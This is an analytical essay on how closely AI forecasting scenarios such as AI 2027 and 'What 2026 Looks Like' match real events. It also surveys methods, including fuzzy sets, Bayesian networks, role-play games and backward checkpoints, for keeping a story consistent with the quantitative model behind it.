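The overall score depends heavily on the kind of average. Seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. If the seven compute predictions averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53%. The group preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power counts only once, which gives between 58% and 66%. It argues that forecasters are mostly unsure what a given amount of computing power will achieve, and that the other categories test this more directly. That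 seems right, but the higher figures better show how well the construction of data centres was predicted.

The choice matters most when someone uses the pace to predict a date. In the story, takeoff fills the whole of 2027. This table stretches the time since publication by each average:

| Average | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure by category | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
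| The group's headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 results can therefore shift the estimated start of takeoff by eleven months. The group also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and after adjusting for this, it estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

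The authors graded their own work, which is a good reason for caution. But for their headline figure, they chose the kind of average that makes the story look worse.

### Why the score went up

The group graded the story again in August 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives a range of 70–90%, depending on the predictions included and the averaging method, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast.

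Some of the increase may come from changes to the list of predictions. The group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which was behind pace, and this should raise the score. But it also dropped the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly been on pace, and this should lower it. It left out the computing budget of the story's leading Chinese company for lack of data. The list changed, so a reader can't tell how much of the rise from 65% reflects faster progress in AI.

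Revenue did speed up. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI 2027 had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The February grading used OpenAI's revenue for the same comparison. Graders can check a prediction about "the leading company" against whichever company is ahead at the time, but the plot of AI 2027 depends on one company staying ahead throughout.

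The largest forecasting error found in the August grading was about how much attention the public pays to AI. The forecasters had tied this prediction to a particular survey, which showed no increase. Yet they thought AI was obviously a much bigger subject than a year earlier, and wondered if they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, but forecasters who can change the measure after seeing the result will rarely have to admit a mistake.

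### What outsiders made of it

*Checking in on AI-2027* concluded in October 2025 that AI 2027's predictions for August had come true in September, late by "weeks, not months". Its evidence included the 62% that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether AI can do everyday tasks on a computer. The story had predicted 65%.

Readers of the review disagreed about how late this was, partly because "August" can mean the beginning or the end of the month. The score came on 29 September, 5.9 months after the story was published. If the predicted date was 1 August, 3.9 months after publication, real progress ran at 66% of the story's pace. If it was 31 August, the figure is 83%. Both figures are generous because they treat 62% as if it were 65%. The story also used an older version of the test. The reviewer thought the two versions were close enough to compare,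 since skilled people score about 70% on both. But OpenAI's Operator scored 38% on the old version and 31% on the new one, while an earlier Claude model scored 28% on the old and 36% on the new.

The disagreement over SWE-bench is wider. The reviewer credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82%, a score that relies on making many attempts in parallel and selecting one. The AI Futures Project used the 74.5% that another Claude model had scored by the summer. Measured from the project's starting point of 72%, the first score covers 77% of the predicted rise, a month late, and the second covers 19%. One reader doubted that parallel attempts should count, but calculated that even with them, progress had been a third slower than predicted.

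Another outsider keeps an *AI 2027 tracker* of 53 predictions from the story. The main pattern reported after a year was "risks before capabilities". If that holds up, some events are happening in a different order than in the story, and a single measure of pace can't describe that difference. The tracker's creator openly hopes it will create a sense of urgency about AI safety, and asks readers to report any misread predictions.

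Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, mainly because most others were too slow. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. A story that runs 10–30% too fast can easily be more accurate than forecasts like that. But Todd takes the 70–90% figure from the AI Futures Project, so his praise isn't independent evidence for it.

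Other forecasters also made some of the same errors as AI 2027. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people. According to the AI Futures Project, which helped write the analysis, respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue.

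### Were the events just vague?

The mismatch between events and numbers is somewhat smaller than it looks, because AI 2027 divides 2025 into only two periods, "mid" and "late". At 65% of the story's pace, the world at the end of December 2025 should have resembled the story at the end of September, and a three-month delay would have left many events in the right period. Most of the grades for 2025 could therefore have been good even if every event depended strictly on its number.

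Some events were also worded so vaguely that they could be marked correct even if the number behind them was far off. In the story, companies in mid-2025 advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but the agents "struggle to get widespread usage". The AI Futures Project marked this as apparently correct, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent that July with an animation in which it books a trip, and few people used it. The footnote to the passage gives the prediction of 65% on OSWorld. But OpenAI was already offering Operator, which scored 38%, and a company could advertise an agent that orders burritos at either score. The grade would almost certainly have been the same if progress on OSWorld had stopped.

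"Widespread" is just as open to interpretation. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that web browsers with built-in agents from OpenAI and Perplexity had trouble attracting users, but that about half of the people with Walmart's app had tried its shopping assistant. A grader who counts that assistant as an agent could call the prediction wrong by early 2026.

Some sentences were more specific, but the graders didn't require the details to be right. In the story, coding agents take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and Teams. The AI Futures Project didn't think this was especially common, but marked the spirit of the prediction as correct because people were giving agents more independence. Other sentences couldn't turn out wrong because they were already true when the story came out. The authors pointed this out about their description of how a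 company writes down rules for its AI and trains the AI to follow them.

### Events with causes of their own

The prediction about OpenBrain's lead was specific enough to check, and it was wrong. The story puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months.

Slower progress doesn't explain why the real lead was shorter than the story's either. If every company improved at 65% of the story's pace, a rival would need longer to make up the same difference in ability, and the story's lead of three to nine months would become about five to fourteen. The real lead was shorter because it depends on how well companies compete, which a forecast of AI's overall progress doesn't cover. One reader doubted that any company was in the lead, since different companies were ahead at different things.

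The clearest case so far of an event in AI 2027 diverging from the numbers involves China. In the story's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes getting them computing power. In August, the AI Futures Project thought this had not happened, although the related numbers were holding up well. The story puts China's best models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and one index of AI abilities showed a gap of about four months, which the group suspected was too low. The group also still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. A writer who knew both numbers exactly would still not have known what the Chinese government would do.

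In August, it might still have been too early to call this a miss, because at 75% of the story's pace the world had only reached about the story's April 2026. That argument was much weaker by 1 December, since the story's June had begun even at a 70% pace. On that date, Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, noted that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing independently. There is also little reason to expect a government to act later just because AI is improving more slowly. It might act earlier if it is worried about falling behind.

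The two explanations therefore apply to different kinds of event. Scenes of people using AI products were vague, so they still matched what happened when the numbers fell short of the forecast. The predictions about rivals and governments were wrong even where the related numbers were about right.

### A story from 2021

Kokotajlo's earlier story, "What 2026 Looks Like", can be checked against more years of events. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and described each year from 2022 to 2026. He based the size of the AI models in the story partly on trends in Ajeya Cotra's work, but had nothing like the forecasting models behind AI 2027.

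*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) marks 35 predictions from the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The evaluation's own totals for the middle columns are 8 and 6, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

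This is an impressive result for a story whose author never claimed that every detail would come true. The evaluator also rated each prediction's difficulty, and every failed prediction had at least gone beyond what most experts then believed. But the scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the evaluator changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

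The story's successes include a good estimate of the computing power used in 2024's largest training run, and the prediction that AI revenue would be high enough by 2023 to pay back training costs within about a year. But the story also predicted that in 2024 excitement about AI would fade and the chip shortage would ease as new factories opened. The evaluator's impression was that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and that the story underestimated AI's abilities.

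Kokotajlo reviewed the story himself in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He says he expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots regularly by 2026, and puts the real number in the billions. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda that would help split the internet into separate ones for liberals and conservatives, and he thinks he basically got this wrong. AI was more capable and more widely used than in the story, but the political consequences were much smaller.

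His explanation for the miss has little to do with AI. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to be favouring the left in their moderation decisions, and he assumed they would soon use AI to do it more effectively and provoke a backlash. Instead, favouring the left went out of fashion, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump. He also wonders if the propaganda might be as widespread as he predicted without anyone noticing, since the people who run it don't publish their results, in which case nobody can grade the event.

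One of the successes had a different cause from the one in the story. The story has capable AI agents in 2025, after companies train language models to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Agents did arrive that year, but companies had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. A grader who asks only whether agents arrived would mark the prediction correct, but a writer who had based the next chapter on the game-playing would have gotten later events wrong. Kokotajlo did expect assistants in 2026 to play video games with their users. He says he forgot to work out that this would cost a lot and earn very little.

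Nardo concludes that in both of Kokotajlo's stories the technical forecasts held up and most of the political and cultural ones didn't. The pattern is plausible, but Nardo's evidence about the first story comes from the 2025 evaluation and the interview, so the three sources are not independent. Some forecasts also don't fit the pattern. Kokotajlo predicted the American restrictions on selling chips to China, although he put them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He was also right that AI would not noticeably raise GDP by 2026. His forecast about chip factories was wrong, and it was at least as technical as it was political.

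### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra chose five kinds of task and made two forecasts for each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of 13 August:

| | Easier task | Result | Harder task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
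| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple game that lasts two hours | Probably done | Make an excellent one that lasts ten | Not done |
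| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

Cotra concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted. The count alone doesn't show that, so her conclusion relies on her judgement of how close AI had come to the milestones it hadn't reached. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year. About 60% of the period had passed by August, so an even pace would give three, and AI had managed between two and five, depending on the doubtful cases. Her conclusion also fits her experience with software, where Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes her January forecasts as much too conservative by March.

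For a storyteller, the birthday party is probably the most useful result. Cotra gave it the same 80% as the Olympiad problem. Several AI systems got a perfect score at the Olympiad in July, but in August she still couldn't say whether any had organised a party from start to finish. She suspects that AI could do it if someone put more effort into the setup, and spent more on computing, than a child's party is worth. So the ability may exist without the event ever happening. Similarly, AI had found new proofs and counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the journal paper.

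Cotra admits that she picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She used two AI models to help with the scoring, and they gave different answers about the party.

### What the samples leave out

*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) shows a pattern similar to the one in AI 2027. It judges three of Aschenbrenner's predictions to be on track, including growth in effective compute and investment in AI. It judges one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade and leave American companies with a lasting advantage. In mid-2026, the best of these models were three to six months behind. One reader objected that this is still a long way behind, and the scorecard's author agreed that the verdict depends on what "fade" means.

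Some grades also go out of date quickly. For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Jamie Harris had Claude check the claims in Aschenbrenner's essay in March 2026. The clearest miss was the essay's forecast of $100 billion in annual revenue, when the most generous estimate was $60 billion. Four months later, on Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion. Whether this counts as meeting the forecast depends on whether the companies' revenues can be combined.

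None of these records is enough to estimate a rate of drift. The 35 predictions from "What 2026 Looks Like" are too few. Even if they were independent and randomly chosen, the margin of error on the 54% would be about 16 percentage points either way, but they come from one author and many depend on each other. It is also unclear how many predictions a story contains. When the evaluator had an AI model search the same text, the model found two predictions that the evaluator had missed.

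The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, provides a larger sample, though of forecasts rather than stories. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 48% hit rate is close to the 54% for Kokotajlo's story, but the comparison means little because the report looks one year ahead and picks claims that it can check, while Kokotajlo was writing up to three years ahead and trying to describe a whole world. The report's forecasts also don't come from a takeoff model, so they can't show how often events differ from a model's numbers.

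Graders can also only mark claims that are definite enough to check. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard warns that this favours quantitative claims over strategic ones that may matter more. People also choose which stories to grade. AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* were famous, and "What 2026 Looks Like" had begun to look prescient before anyone marked it. If someone else wrote an equally detailed story in 2021 and got nearly everything wrong, probably nobody has graded it.

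## Which methods keep a story consistent with its model?

A land-use model can calculate how much forest a region loses if food prices rise, but not whether the government will protect it. Environmental researchers therefore often write stories about the parts of the future that their models leave out, and they have established methods for combining the stories with the models.

*Methods for translating narrative scenarios into quantitative assessments of land use change* (Mallampalli, Mavrommati and colleagues, 2016) calls the most common approach "story and simulation". Experts or stakeholders (people with an interest in the outcome, such as farmers and officials) write a story about the future, which researchers turn into input values for a model. After running the model, they can use the results to revise the story, and may repeat the cycle several times. The Intergovernmental Panel on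 Climate Change also combined stories with numbers in its emissions scenarios of 2000. *Telling better stories* (Kemp-Benedict, 2012) describes those scenarios as both widely cited and widely criticised.

The environmental scientist Joseph Alcamo identified two difficulties with the approach. First, the story's descriptions have to be converted into numbers. Food imports may rise "a lot" in the story, but the model needs a percentage. Second, another team can't easily reproduce the result, because the story's writers leave many of their assumptions unstated.

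Story and simulation mostly converts stories into numbers, while the writer of an AI story usually starts with the numbers. Researchers discard most of the story because a model has only a few inputs, but a writer who starts from a curve has to add nearly everything. Two good writers will also produce different stories from the same curve, so the story itself can't be expected to be reproducible. It is more reasonable to expect two readers who estimate the numbers from its events to get similar results, close to the model's.

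Mallampalli and colleagues review ten ways of translating stories into model inputs. They warn that the default for many modellers, reading the existing literature and interpreting the story themselves, may not be the best choice. Of the more formal methods, fuzzy sets, Bayesian networks and role-playing games look most useful for AI stories.

### What does "high" mean?

A fuzzy set of "high" numbers can include a number to a degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either includes it or doesn't. Researchers work out the degrees by asking people what range of numbers they associate with the word "high".

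As an invented example, suppose a story has AI doing a "high" share of office work in 2031. Five readers take this to mean 25–40%, 30–50%, 40–60%, 50–80% and 60–90%. The lowest figure is 25%, the highest is 90%, and the median of the five midpoints is 50%. A simple fuzzy set gives 50% a membership of 1, which falls in a straight line to 0 at 25% and at 90%. If a model needs a single number, researchers can use the centre of gravity of this triangle:

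(25 + 50 + 90)/3 = 55%

A writer can use the same triangle in reverse to check a word against the model's output. If the model gives 70%, that figure's membership in "high" is (90 − 70)/(90 − 50) = 0.5, so the word is defensible. At 30%, the membership is only 0.2, and the writer should probably choose a weaker word.

European researchers have tested the method in workshops. In one exercise, scientists standing in for stakeholders gave ranges that turned a "high increase" in Europe's food imports into 88% and a "low increase" into 22%. In an earlier test, stakeholders quickly produced values for a model's main inputs, and each word had a consistent numerical meaning. But the values changed a lot from one round to the next, and the researchers concluded that a project needs at least two rounds and preferably three. Stakeholders in Central Asia chose such extreme GDP growth that the researchers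 had to cap it at the most their model could represent.

Fuzzy sets can detect drift at publication caused by a badly chosen word, such as "boom" for 3% growth, but not a contradiction between two words. Mallampalli and colleagues point out that the method ignores how the variables affect each other. A story could therefore call both unemployment and consumer spending "high", with each word matching its number, without explaining how spending stays high when so many people are out of work.

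### Writing the causes down

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects, with a table of probabilities showing how each variable depends on its immediate causes. Researchers in Maine used such networks to turn stakeholders' stories into maps of future land use, which helped land managers see where conservation and development might conflict.

For an AI story, a network would mainly force the writer to put numbers on the linking assumptions. Take the invented insurance company that closes its claims department. Suppose that if AI can handle most claims, there is a 40% chance that the company hands them over within a year, and that otherwise the chance is 5%. Suppose too that the company closes the department with a probability of 25% if it has handed the claims over and 2% if it hasn't. The probability of a closure is then

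AI can handle most claims: 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 11.2%

AI can't: 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 3.2%

The closure is about 3.6 times as likely if AI can handle the claims as it is if AI can't. Someone who thought both possibilities equally likely before hearing about the closure should then give a 78% chance that AI can handle the claims. The scene is therefore decent evidence of what AI can do in the story, but far from proof.

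A network can help with both kinds of drift. Before publication, it shows the writer which events are improbable given the model's numbers. After publication, the writer can replace a guess with data. If only 10% of insurers turn out to hand over claims that AI can handle, the probability of a closure falls from 11.2% to 4.3%, even though AI is no less capable. The writer can then see that the assumption about adoption caused the drift and correct it without changing the forecast of AI's abilities.

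Bayesian networks have a serious weakness for stories about takeoff because they can't contain loops. The main part of most takeoff models is a loop in which better AI speeds up research, which then improves AI. A writer could draw a separate network for each year, but Mallampalli and colleagues warn that this gets tedious. They also report that people find conditional probabilities hard to estimate. Land-use researchers have used these networks successfully, but nobody appears to have tested them on an AI story.

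### Letting other people make the decisions

In role-playing games about land use, players act out the choices that a model can't simulate. One group of researchers used a game to make maps from stories about the future and farmers' accounts of how they make decisions. According to Mallampalli and colleagues, researchers may need to run a game several times before the results are consistent. They also have to make sure that players act as they think people really would, rather than in ways that make the game more interesting.

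The tabletop exercises behind AI 2027 work in a similar way. AI Futures Project says it has run more than 30, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff, and journalists. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the senior officials on the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis.

The length of a turn matters when a writer uses a game for a story. In *Intelligence Rising*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, four to twelve people play AI companies and governments, and each round covers two years. The whole takeoff in AI 2027 would fit into half a round. A writer who wanted to know how a government reacts to each new model would need turns of a month or two.

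Games can reveal when a character does something that nobody in that position would do, a type of drift that no calculation will catch. But someone still has to keep the numbers right. If a player's missiles destroy a quarter of OpenBrain's data centres, for example, its computing power has to be reduced before the next turn, or the game will drift from the model just as a written story can.

There is little evidence that players' decisions predict real ones. 25 games is also a small sample, even for a survey of what players think. If China invaded Taiwan in five of them, the 20% rate would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The true uncertainty would be larger, because the games share a starting point and many organisers.

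### Numbers beside the text, and predictions to grade

*AI 2027* displays some of its figures next to the story. For example, a graphic beside the passage about new data centres shows the computation used to train GPT-3, GPT-4 and the fictional Agent-1. Readers can compare such figures with the background forecasts as soon as a story is published, so they should be able to spot where it has drifted from its model.

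Review can expose places where a story departs from its model, but it doesn't prevent them. AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, says that hundreds of people reviewed the text. The published version still gives OpenBrain a different revenue from the forecast's, an error a writer could avoid by using one spreadsheet to supply the figure to both the forecast and the story. It also gives the wrong multiple when it compares a training run with GPT-4's, and only a person checking the sentence would catch that. AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind about a forecast so much that it would have written the story substantially differently. The blogger titotal found that the published graph didn't come from the model, which is good evidence that outsiders will check a story's numbers if they have access to them.

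A writer needs dated predictions to detect drift after publication, because displayed numbers can't reveal it. AI Futures Project says it worked hard to fill AI 2027 with concrete claims that could turn out false. It now grades those claims and uses the grades as another way to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. Grading has the best record of any method here because it has found real mismatches. For instance, it found that China's government had not brought the country's AI projects together, even though the related figures for Chinese AI were about right.

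A list made for measuring drift would put each event next to its number and linking assumption. An invented entry might read:

- **Number:** AI does 12% of all work by the end of 2029.
- **Event:** the largest accountancy firms hire a third fewer graduates than in 2025.
- **Linking assumption:** firms leave posts empty before they dismiss anyone.

If hiring falls by a third while AI does only 4% of all work, a grader who looks only at the event would count it as a success. Reading the whole entry lets the grader see that the number was wrong and that the event probably had another cause.

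The writer should also decide in advance what would count as a failure. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard*, for example, lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts. If the forecasters who tied public interest in AI to one survey had done the same, they would have had less room to look for a better measure after the survey contradicted their forecast.

A list of predictions also gives writers a reason to be vague. Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that taking a specific position is valuable even when it is unlikely to be right. A writer who cares only about the final score will avoid the claims readers would learn the most from. Graders can partly correct for this by comparing the story with other people's forecasts of the same things. Such comparisons are possible because AI Futures Project invited its readers in January 2026 to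 forecast the year's benchmark scores, revenues, AI speedups and public opinion.

### Asking what happens next

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals turn out to have serious flaws when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the policy improves the world. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

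The group gives the example of a draft of its next scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. The writers then realised that the two countries would struggle to make a robust agreement without technology to check each other's compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

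This kind of scrutiny catches drift before publication, especially events in an impossible order or characters who ignore an obvious opportunity. A reader of the essay objected that equilibrium is a poor guide when leaders act on ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The essay already addresses part of this objection. It says that actors don't always pursue their own interests but that the reasons should be explicit, so a president in a story can turn down a good deal if the writer knows why.

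The evidence for scenario scrutiny is the writers' own account of a few cases, none of which compares a scrutinised story with an unscrutinised one. The essay also acknowledges that writing a detailed scenario can make its writers too confident in it. A story can also be consistent in its politics while its economy grows at a third of the model's rate.

### Working backwards from the ending

A writer can also start with the ending and work out what must have happened earlier. Ryan Greenblatt does this in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 essay for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt thought this was only about 6% likely, but he asked what people should see during 2026 if Anthropic was right.

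He used AI 2027 as a template. In his judgement, the story reaches this level of ability in September 2027, and AI in October 2025 was about as good as the story's AI in June 2025. The story takes 27 months to cover the distance. To finish by March 2027, reality would have 17 months:

17/27 ≈ 0.6

He therefore shortened the story's timeline to about 60% of its length and adjusted the details by judgement. These are some of the resulting checkpoints:

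| Date | Speed of research engineers | Tasks that AI usually completes would take an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times normal | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times normal | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times normal | Many months |

By December 2026, AI would be doing virtually all research engineering. In the checkpoints leading up to that, the length of task AI can complete grows from one working day in March to ten in June, doubling about every four weeks. That is much faster than the doubling every 4.5 months that the model behind AI 2027 began with. Greenblatt expected much slower progress, with December 2026 looking roughly like the March checkpoint.

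This method can catch both kinds of drift in a story. Before publication, the writer can compare each checkpoint with the model's value for that date and see whether the plot has to move faster than the model allows. After publication, readers can find out that the story is off course before the date of its ending. Greenblatt also stated in advance that if June 2026 matched the fast timeline, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%.

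The checkpoints have been hard to judge, as Greenblatt warned they might be. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting an average speedup of 4, already above the checkpoint for June, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them. A writer should therefore base checkpoints on quantities that someone outside the company can observe.

### Can readers recover the numbers?

None of these methods measures how far a story has drifted. An experiment could, by testing whether readers can work out the model's numbers from the events alone. Nobody appears to have published such a trial, so this is a proposal:

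1. The researchers remove every figure that comes from the model, including any boxes and footnotes.
2. Readers who don't know the story read it up to a certain date.
3. They estimate the model's variables for that date, such as the share of tasks that AI could do, the share it actually does, the AI research speedup and the growth of world output.
4. The researchers compare the estimates with the model's values.

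The spread of the answers matters as much as the median. Suppose a model has the world economy growing by 12% a year, and readers of three different stories give these invented estimates:

| | Median estimate | Middle 80% of estimates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 11% | 8–15% | The events fit the model |
| Story B | 3% | 2–5% | The events have drifted |
| Story C | 11% | 1–40% | The events fit almost any growth rate |

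Story C would pass a test that used only the median, even though its readers were guessing. The researchers would also need a control group that sees only the date and a one-sentence summary. If that group also answers 11%, the events in Story A added nothing to what readers could infer from the date and summary.

The main problem is that readers bring their own linking assumptions. A typical economist and someone who trusts GATE could agree on what the story's AI can do and still estimate growth very differently. The researchers could therefore show the writer's linking assumptions to a random half of the readers. If those readers recover the model's numbers and the others don't, the events follow from the model, and the writer only needs to make the assumptions clearer in the story. If neither group recovers them, the writer has to change the events.

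The test measures drift at publication, but researchers could repeat it with new readers every few years. In 2026, readers might conclude from a wave of layoffs that AI can do 30% of office work. If employers turn out to be slow to use AI, readers in 2030 might conclude from the same scene that it can do 60%. Because the text and the model would be the same, the change in the estimates would show how far the events had drifted since publication.
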